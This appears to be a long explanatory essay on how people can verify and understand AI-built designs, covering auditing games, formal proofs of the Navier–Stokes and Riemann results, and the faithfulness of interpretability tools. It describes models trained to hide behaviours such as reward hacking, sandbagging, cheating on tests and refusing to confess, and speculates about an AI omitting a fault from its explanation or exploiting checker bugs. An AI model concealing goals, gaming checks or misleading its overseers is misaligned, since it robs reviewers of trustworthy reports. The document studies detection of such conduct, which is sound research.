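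Another test is to change the design in an intended way. If the hospital wants patients of equal rank to stay in order of arrival, the programmer can make each comparison use arrival time to break ties. Someone who does this, and says beforehand what will change and what will stay the same, knows which part of the design produces which effect. The test is weak if it allows retraining, because the training algorithm finds the changes and researchers don't have to know which weights to change. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained unwanted behaviours into 56 language models this way, and all 56 then showed the behaviour they were trained to show more strongly than the original model did.

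An examiner can also *plant a fault* and ask somebody to find it. If the examiner deletes the routine's last comparison, 16 of the 24 orders come out wrong, and anyone who tries a few inputs will notice. If the examiner instead adds a line that puts patient number 4,711 first, tests will almost certainly miss it, but a person reading the routine will wonder what the line is for. Finding the second fault is therefore evidence that somebody read the routine rather than only testing it.

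The most demanding test is to rebuild the design from the explanation alone. A second programmer reads the account of the five comparisons, writes a new routine, and compares it with the original. The account doesn't mention that the original leaves equal ranks in place, so the new routine may swap them, in which case the two outputs will differ for ranks 1, 1, 2, 3. The second programmer has to invent whatever the explanation leaves out, so rebuilding is a good way to find gaps. Researchers build partial replacements for large networks and measure their faithfulness, but they do not write a working language model from a description of one.

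### Looking for behaviours that someone has hidden

Researchers have run the planted-fault test on language models as *auditing games*. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams who do not know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its training scores answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found it. In a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Auditors could not identify these models with only black-box access, which lets them query a model but not examine its internals.

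Four teams are too few to tell which tools made the difference, and nobody can repeat a game with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confession. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations on AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using either 3,000 sample conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by rewarding evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well.

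The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one further tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one was a match. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool in addition to chat | What the tool uses | Success rate |
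|---|---|---|
| None | Inputs and outputs | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Inputs and outputs | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | Inputs and outputs | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | Inputs and outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | Inputs and outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

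The three best tools work on behaviour alone, and each uses a second language model to write many prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than plain chat.

Five tools that use the model's internals helped on one kind of target, models trained on documents and less thoroughly trained to evade, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training penalised confessions, they lowered it by three to four points. One of the tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. In the document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it brought up features about AI governance, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, against 1 of 16 with chat alone. Forcing the opening of the model's answer, which doesn't require understanding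 the mechanism, worked in 15 of 16.

Most of the success came from behaviour and from traces of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work there, and the agent could use this as a clue. No internal tool helped the agent find that behaviour. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, at 83% to 87%, probably because it leads the model to write more documents like those it learned from. Using these tools well requires some understanding that training leaves a model inclined to reproduce its training text, but no knowledge of the circuits involved. The scoring didn't require that knowledge either, since the agent only had to name the behaviour, not the part of the network that produced it.

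The reverse also happened, when evidence from inside the network did not lead the agent to the fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were very close to the fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

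These results don't make internal access useless. A stronger agent might have made better use of the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap between what a tool offers and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents become more capable. The models they audited may also be unusually easy, because training on a single narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network. Even so, the average success rate was 22.2% on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, and no tool beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points. A model that had acquired a bad objective during ordinary training, and had reason to hide it, could well be harder to audit. An auditor also can't conclude much from finding nothing when the method misses a known fault more than three times in four.

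### The feeling of understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand how something works. They asked people to rate their understanding of things such as sewing machines and crossbows, write a detailed explanation of how each worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were consistently lower. People were overconfident specifically about causally complex things, and judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or baking a cake much more accurately. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, add that adults recognise the illusion through explaining.

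*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists, too, can mistake a sense of understanding for the real thing. AI designs readily produce this illusion because they are causally complex and often come with a tidy diagram. A reviewer's statement that "I see how this works" is therefore very weak evidence of understanding. Asking for a written explanation before the reviewer signs anything takes little effort, and the four tests can then show whether the explanation is any good.

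### Teams, and an AI that explains

Nobody understands the whole of a modern airliner. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that individual understanding is coarse and full of gaps, even among scientists, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. It seems right to say that a team understands a design if its members can pass the tests together.

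When a team divides a design among its members, the weak places are where the parts meet. Suppose the hospital manager works with the engineer who maintains the waiting list. She knows that the claim about the routine doesn't specify the order of patients with equal rank, but he assumes that the routine keeps them in order of arrival. Each understands their own part, yet patients still lose their places. So a team needs somebody who understands what each part guarantees to the others, even if that person couldn't explain how any of the parts works inside. That person has to understand the claims, which are far fewer than the lines of code.

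An AI could also explain the design to people, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can acquire understanding by being told. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski holds that a person has to grasp things first-hand, and Alison Hills that understanding is an ability, which one person cannot give another just by stating something. Others reply that a listener with the right background can easily gain understanding this way. For example, someone who hears that a colleague was late because of traffic understands why. People mostly lack that background for a large network, so they would need something more like a course than an answer. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, argues that an AI used as a tool or collaborator can promote one practical kind of understanding in people, though it cannot have that kind itself.

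A safety review should judge people's understanding of a design by what they can do once the AI stops helping. If they can predict and change the design only by asking the AI, their trust in the design rests on their trust in the AI. This is a particular problem when the same AI wrote the design. It could leave the line about patient 4,711 out of its explanation, by mistake or otherwise, and readers would still feel that they understood everything. A third party can test for this by planting faults in the design before the AI explains it and counting how many the readers find.

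### What makes one explanation better than another

Two research groups, led by Bilal Chughtai in 2023 and Dashiell Stander in 2024, studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same network, but the mechanisms they described contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin from this case and ask how to choose between such explanations.

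One account of mechanistic interpretability sets four conditions for a valid explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that could turn out false. These conditions are not enough. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input meets them all, and is even a formal proof that this input produces this output, but it is nearly useless because it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing about any other input.

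Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade valid explanations by *explanatory virtues*, properties they take to be signs of truth, which they collect from four traditions in the philosophy of science. An explanation should fit the data, rule out a lot, contain no contradictions, and connect with general laws about networks. It should also account for several observations together, which they measure as log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))], where E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. Suppose E gives a model a 1/2 chance of answering a question correctly in English and the same chance in French, but attributes both answers to one shared component, so both are right or both are wrong. The probability that both are right is then 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if the answers were independent. If both are right, the measure is log₂ [(1/2) / (1/4)], or one bit.

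Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important. *Simplicity* can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation, and they admit that nobody has settled which measure suits networks. *Fruitfulness* is success on data that was not available when the explanation was made, as in the prediction test. An explanation E is *hard to vary* if every small edit lowers its score, log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. Current methods meet these standards unevenly. Accounts of circuits do well on causal detail, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom connect it to others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs, which use the length of a proof as a measure of understanding, satisfy many of the virtues.

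This scoring has a weakness for safety purposes. If patient 4,711 never appears in a thousand observed runs of the hospital routine with the extra line, then "it sorts by rank" and "it sorts by rank but puts patient 4,711 first" both give the data a probability of 1, so the first term is zero for each. The second explanation is true but scores lower because it is more complex. A single run with that patient, at any rank but the most urgent, would make it score higher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give their top grade for fruitfulness only to methods that hold up even on adversarially chosen data, which helps if the adversary thinks to include patient 4,711. A proof does not depend on that guess. The extra line makes it false that the ranks always come out in rising order, so a sound checker will not accept a proof that they do.

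## Proofs that are checked but not understood

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have had to decide how to judge proofs that a computer has checked but no person can follow. Mathematics is an easier case than engineering because a conjecture has usually been stated long before anyone proves it, and there is no machine or environment to describe incorrectly. If proof without understanding is enough in any field, it should be enough in mathematics.

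### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and argued, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that it can contain none of them. In each case one could shrink the arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original, so no map needs five colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by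 hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had always been convincing, open to formalisation, and *surveyable*, meaning that a person can follow the whole proof. Nobody could survey this one, so anyone who accepted it was relying on something like a laboratory experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who owe many results to a genius called Simon. Simon gives ordinary proofs at first, but later announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although he granted that people have better grounds for trusting computers.

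Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability was never part of what makes an argument a proof. Surveying an argument is one way to check whether it is a proof, and using a computer is another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, which are only as reliable as whoever carried them out.

Teller seems to be right about the concept, but Tymoczko's worry about evidence remains, since it is unclear how the Martians know that Simon is reliable. Later work on the theorem suggests an answer. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of the proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Rocq, then called Coq, and anyone can run a checker on it. If Simon handed over a formal proof, the Martians would have to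 take his word only for what the theorem was.

### Readers as a check on proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea of proving software correct. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a program meets its specification is long and dull, so it never gets such readers. They imagined a programmer who runs an automatic verifier and gets a huge printout with the message "VERIFIED". In their view, that message could not give anyone the confidence that a mathematician has in a theorem.

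"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that nobody reads these proofs, but its argument relies on readers being more reliable than they are. Readers missed the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and the one in Bentley's binary search for two decades. A proof checker applies the same rules to the dull steps as to the interesting ones. People still read, discuss and reuse the checker itself and the definitions that many proofs share, so the social process now works on those parts.

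Another of their objections has held up better, because a proof checker can't address it. They pointed out that the specifications of real programs are long, untidy and always changing, unlike the statement of a famous theorem.

### Thurston on what proofs are for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians work to advance human understanding. He thought people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to know why four colours are enough, not because they doubted that the theorem was true.

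Thurston had seen the difference in his own career. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although he thought plenty of good work remained. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into explaining how he thought about them, and a large community took the subject further. His theorems were correct in both fields, but other people learned to use his ideas only in the second.

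Supporters of formal proof can answer that writing one teaches people a great deal. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems, which he still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. They also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through it. But the team gained this benefit by working through the steps themselves, and when an AI writes the formal proof, people can get the result without doing that work.

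### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, and the model GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

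The official problem has four alternative statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI's system proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who hears only that "the equations blow up" misunderstands the claim, because that summary leaves out the force. The proof leaves open A and B, which are about fluids with no such force.

The accompanying paper is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported later in September that few mathematicians thought the paper was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. But James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting. These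 were early reactions to a hard paper, and they may soften as people work on it.

People did understand the principle behind the solution, because people had invented it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who layered infinitely many well-behaved flows to make a flow that breaks down. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's agents appear to have overcome this difficulty, but mathematicians find it hard to extract from the paper how they did so.

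A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), notes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow.

### A checked proof beside an unchecked paper

In places, the argument in those 166 pages differs from the one Lean verified, although mathematicians who study them naturally assume the two are the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published on 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code. In their simplest example, they gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, together with a bad proof of it. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted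 the result, so the statement had a verified proof even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

There is a subtler mismatch between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. One of the paper's lemmas concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth function on a square with opposite edges joined, and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. According to the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the solution φ. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

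The reason is easiest to see by writing F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Up to constants, a bound on m + 4 derivatives means that the wave at frequency k has size at most |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply that by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions there are roughly r waves with frequencies near r, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻², and the sum over all r is finite. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma that leaves |k|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs a bound on one more derivative. By this outline both bounds are true, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

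The other mismatch the study analyzes in detail is larger. It concerns an estimate of the effect of pressure, in a step that proves a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound depends on two and can't be converted into the paper's. The paper also cites a published theorem for a key step, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier fact.

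Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. The AI has a formal theorem and a written proof, and it revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this loop checks whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The Lean proof uses its own estimates to reach the final theorem, so the theorem doesn't depend on the paper's versions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So as far as anyone knows, the result holds. But OpenAI presented the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, and it doesn't formalise the paper's versions of these two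 estimates. Two mismatches don't show that the paper's main argument differs from the code's, but a reader who wants to use a particular lemma from the paper has to check it without relying on the Lean proof.

Asking an AI to translate the Lean proof back into English would help, because the text would then at least start from the checked proof, but the study points out that somebody would still have to check the translation. Another approach is to make it easier to inspect whether the text matches the formal proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "blueprint" that volunteers used for the prime number theorem, a map of every formal statement and how the statements depend on each other. *Unit* (2026), which presents an experimental proof checker, proposes that each lemma in the text should have its own counterpart in the formal proof. The checker would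 report which lemmas and definitions each step uses, although *Unit* concedes that even matching reports can't establish that the two arguments agree.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because whether a mathematical text makes sense can depend on the answer to a very hard computational question. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the general case, and they could still compare two particular estimates, with some help from GPT‑6 Astra and a lot of manual work.

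### How a small kernel checks 17 million lines

There was no paper to compare for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. If one person would need a year to read the million lines that Codex wrote, reading these would take about 17 years. Press reports that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages are doubtful, since Alpöge has apologised for a joke about that figure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his warning that his account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

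The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. They could say this because Lean separates constructing a proof from checking it. People, search programs and AI systems can construct proofs by any method. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished proof against a few fixed rules. One rule is that a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P together give a proof of Q.

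A short theorem shows how finding a proof differs from checking it. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, one has to supply a whole number j with n² = 2j + 1. Someone proposes j = 2k² + 2k, and the kernel confirms that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The check is the same whether j came from a teacher, a lucky guess or a language model.

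Length therefore matters much less when a kernel checks a proof than when a person does. If an author made one mistake in every 100,000 lines and nobody caught any of them, 17 million lines would contain about 170 mistakes. The kernel applies the same rules to each line, so belief in the whole proof depends mainly on whether the kernel is correct, and the kernel is a short program that people can read and test. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

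Length still matters a little, because a longer proof has more chances to trigger a bug in the checker. An AI that tries millions of variations until one passes could find a bug that no one writing a proof in good faith would trigger. A reader of Computational Complexity raised this possibility about the Navier–Stokes agents.

The Riemann check took precautions against accepting an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes the joint statement, describes how the organisations exported the proof as inert data, so that no malicious code in the original files could affect the result. They then ran it through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, but those formal proofs also rest on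 assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so anyone who proves that a checker for Lean will never accept a contradiction must assume more than Lean does.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Together, these checks are better evidence than most published theorems have. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still had not decided by December whether to award its prize. The institute's rules, which predate this kind of AI, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Maynard was delighted that somebody had solved the problem, but noted that no human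 yet fully understands the proof.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. This is easier because the statement is short. In Mathlib, Lean's main library, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

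Even this takes some knowledge to read. The statement excludes the numbers −2(n + 1), which are −2, −4, −6 and so on, because zeta is known to be zero there and the statement would otherwise be false. The exception for 1 looks odd to a mathematician, because zeta has no value there. But every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's zeta has an arbitrary value at 1, and the exception keeps that value from affecting whether the statement is true. The 1/2 at the end means a half because the numbers are real, whereas with natural numbers Lean would evaluate it as 0.

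The definitions behind the statement matter just as much, since a proof about a wrongly defined zeta function would be worthless. Reviewers had good reason to trust Mathlib's definition. The library's contributors wrote it before Alpöge's proof existed and had no stake in making the hypothesis easy. Mathlib also contains proofs that this zeta function has familiar properties, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, and at least one of them would very probably have failed if the definition were wrong. This resembles the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, except that it tested the definition and not the proof.

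Reviewers also have to check the *axioms*, the statements that a proof assumes. Proofs in Mathlib normally rest on three standard ones, and Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on. An AI could "prove" the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. The kernel would accept this, but the new axiom would appear in the list. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", would appear there too.

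All this comes to a few pages, against 340,000 pages of proof, but it covers only what the statement says. Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions, but the joint statement certifies only the classical one. Anyone who cites it for the generalised hypothesis makes the mistake the Hansen study warns about, pairing a correct proof with a wrong account of what was proved.

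### From theorems to designs

The argument for the kernel also applies to AI designs. If a checker accepts a proof that a million-line program never writes outside its own memory, reviewers can believe the claim without reading the program, but they still have to judge whether the theorem describes the machine.

The Hansen study's warning is more serious for designs. Suppose an AI writes the braking software for a train, a formal proof and a safety report in English. The report gives the maximum stopping distance as 400 metres, but the theorem in the proof gives it as 500. In the Navier–Stokes case the weaker estimate did no harm, because the code still proved the final theorem from it. But an engineer relying on the safety report might space the signals 450 metres apart, when the train has only been proved to stop within 500. Reviewers should therefore take each figure from the formal statement,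 and not rely on the AI that wrote the proof to explain what the statement means.

Designs change more often than theorems do, and somebody has to repair the proof each time. Formal proofs can make this easier. Terence Tao has described a case where a new paper improved a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11. The mathematicians changed the number in their formal statement and ran Lean again, and about 90% of the thousands of lines still worked. But the change was small, and people knew the argument well. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, they soon gave up and produced their own, which they published in 1997 and which cut the list of arrangements to 633. They could do this because they understood the principle. A company that has only a certificate can ask its AI for a new proof after each change,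 but if the AI fails, the company can't tell whether the new design is unsafe or the proof is just hard to find.

*Reuse* depends even more on understanding. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but people understood it. Heawood used its main idea to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken built on the same idea. So far nobody has taken anything comparable from the 17 million correct lines about the Riemann hypothesis, though it is early. Joseph Myers describes a related loss in Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server. An AI might write a thousand proofs using an awkward definition without objecting, whereas people struggling through those proofs would conclude that the definition needed changing. In a design, an awkward definition of "safe state" may be the first sign that engineers have misunderstood the hazard.

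The largest difference between theorems and designs is that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fully answer Riemann's question, while a proof of a safety property shows only whether the design avoids the hazards that somebody thought to write down. Suppose an AI writes the controller for a train's doors and proves that no door is ever open while the train is moving. The controller might still open the doors on the side away from the platform, and a proof checker would accept the proof anyway, because the property doesn't cover which side the doors open on. An engineer who understands how the controller chooses which doors to open will look for an input that gives the platform's location, and will find that there isn't one.

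## Whether an explanation matches the network

The engineer who spots the fault in the train's door controller relies on her own account of how the controller works. If the account is wrong, she may look in the wrong place or approve an unsafe controller. If the controller is written in code, she can check her account against the code. This is much harder with a trained network, because researchers usually explain one by describing only a small part of it or a more readable network that imitates it. People can follow such an explanation, unlike the Riemann proof, but it lacks the proof's guarantee of correctness and may not match the network.

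*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually measure it on a sample of inputs, but in 2026 two groups used neural network verifiers to examine it over whole regions of inputs. Many of the explanations they tested matched the network on the sampled inputs but not on nearby ones.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that is said to produce a given behaviour. The components can be single neurons or larger units, such as the attention heads that move information between words. Features are the labelled patterns of activity that the auditing agent read from a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that features describe a network's activity in isolation, whereas a circuit shows how components in different layers act on each other to produce an output.

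To find a circuit, researchers *patch* components, which means replacing a component's output with another value, such as zero, its average, or its value on another input. A simple search starts with the whole network and patches one component at a time. If the network's output on the sample inputs hardly changes, the component stays patched. Otherwise, the search restores it. The components left unpatched at the end are the circuit.

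Suppose somebody runs this search on Bollig's network for the maximum, and all the sample inputs are positive. The third unit matters only when x₂ is negative, so the search removes it. The remaining circuit fits every sample and suggests a tidy explanation of how the network finds the larger number, but the circuit gives the wrong answer for inputs like −3 and −2.

The analyst's choices also affect which circuit a search finds. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that a circuit can depend heavily on how the search measures the change in output and how much change it tolerates. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that different analyses can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model. The paper also says that circuit searches assume each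 of the smallest units does exactly one thing.

### Replacement networks

That assumption often fails for neurons in language models, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated subjects. So researchers train a second network whose units are easier to interpret, and base their explanations on those units.

GPT-2 represents each word at each layer as a list h of 768 numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* turns this into a much longer list f and then tries to recover h from it:

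f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of f are zero. Each entry of f is one feature. The GPT-2 autoencoder discussed below has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical word. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

A *transcoder* has the same form but a harder task. It takes the input to one of the model's multi-layer blocks and predicts that block's output, so it replaces a computation rather than just a list of numbers. Researchers can then trace circuits through the transcoder's features instead of the model's neurons.

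Developers usually judge both kinds of replacement by their error on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich object that hardly anyone checks whether the explanation still holds for an input chosen to make it fail. Researchers can add a correction that makes the replacement exact for one particular input, but the correction has to change with the input and doesn't explain anything.

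### Changing one word

In one example, Ladner and Althoff gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features had biological labels, such as mould growth and cellular processes. A safety auditor who reads features might block the request because of them. Ladner and Althoff then considered harmless changes, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and searched the region of internal activity around those variants. They found a point where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight. The features that replaced them included ones about professional accountability and research methods.

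They repeated this kind of search for five model families on sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they chose the content word with the most dictionary senses, then paraphrased the text at three strengths. The mildest paraphrase replaced one earlier word with a synonym, the next replaced all earlier content words, and for the strongest a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the chosen word. For each layer, they drew a box around the internal representations the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from the original text's 20.

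They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of 20 share s features, the overlap is s / (40 − s). An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means they share about two. The table gives the overlap at each model's worst layer.

| Model and replacement | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
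|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
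| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The GPT-2 autoencoder is the extreme case. For the other eight replacements, changing one word to a synonym left about 11 to 16 of the 20 features in place at the worst layer. That is still a lot of change for a synonym, and a better search might find even less overlap.

However, the points the search found need not correspond to any sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses 2,304 numbers per word, a box around the representations of just two sentences has up to 2²³⁰⁴ corners, and at most two of those corners correspond to the sentences themselves. The search could combine one number from the first sentence with the next from the second. So these results show that the explanation is fragile in a region around real paraphrases, but not that a user could type a sentence that fools the auditor.

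The features may also change for a good reason, since a faithful explanation should change when the model computes something different. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model predicts a different next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. High overlap doesn't prove quality either, because an autoencoder that always activated the same 20 features would score 1 without explaining anything. Judging the replacement therefore requires comparing it with the model.

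### A certified bound on the gap

Ladner and Althoff call an autoencoder *δ-equivalent* to the model over a box if, for every h in the box, every number in ĥ is within δ of the corresponding number in h. A transcoder's output must likewise be within δ of the output of the block it replaces. They use a verifier to find the smallest δ it can prove, and search for points with large differences to get a lower bound on the maximum difference.

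The verifier has to analyze the model and its replacement together. Suppose that for an input h between 0 and 10, a block outputs 2h and its transcoder outputs 1.9h. If the verifier bounds them separately, it gets the ranges 0 to 20 and 0 to 19, which allow a gap of 20. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1h, which never exceeds 1. So Ladner and Althoff build a single network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other.

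For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the gap was typically proved to be below 1. Paraphrases changed the model's own numbers by about as much, so the autoencoder's error can be as large as the effect it is supposed to reveal. The proven bound grew in later layers, but so did the gaps that the search found, so the trend isn't just a weakness of the verifier.

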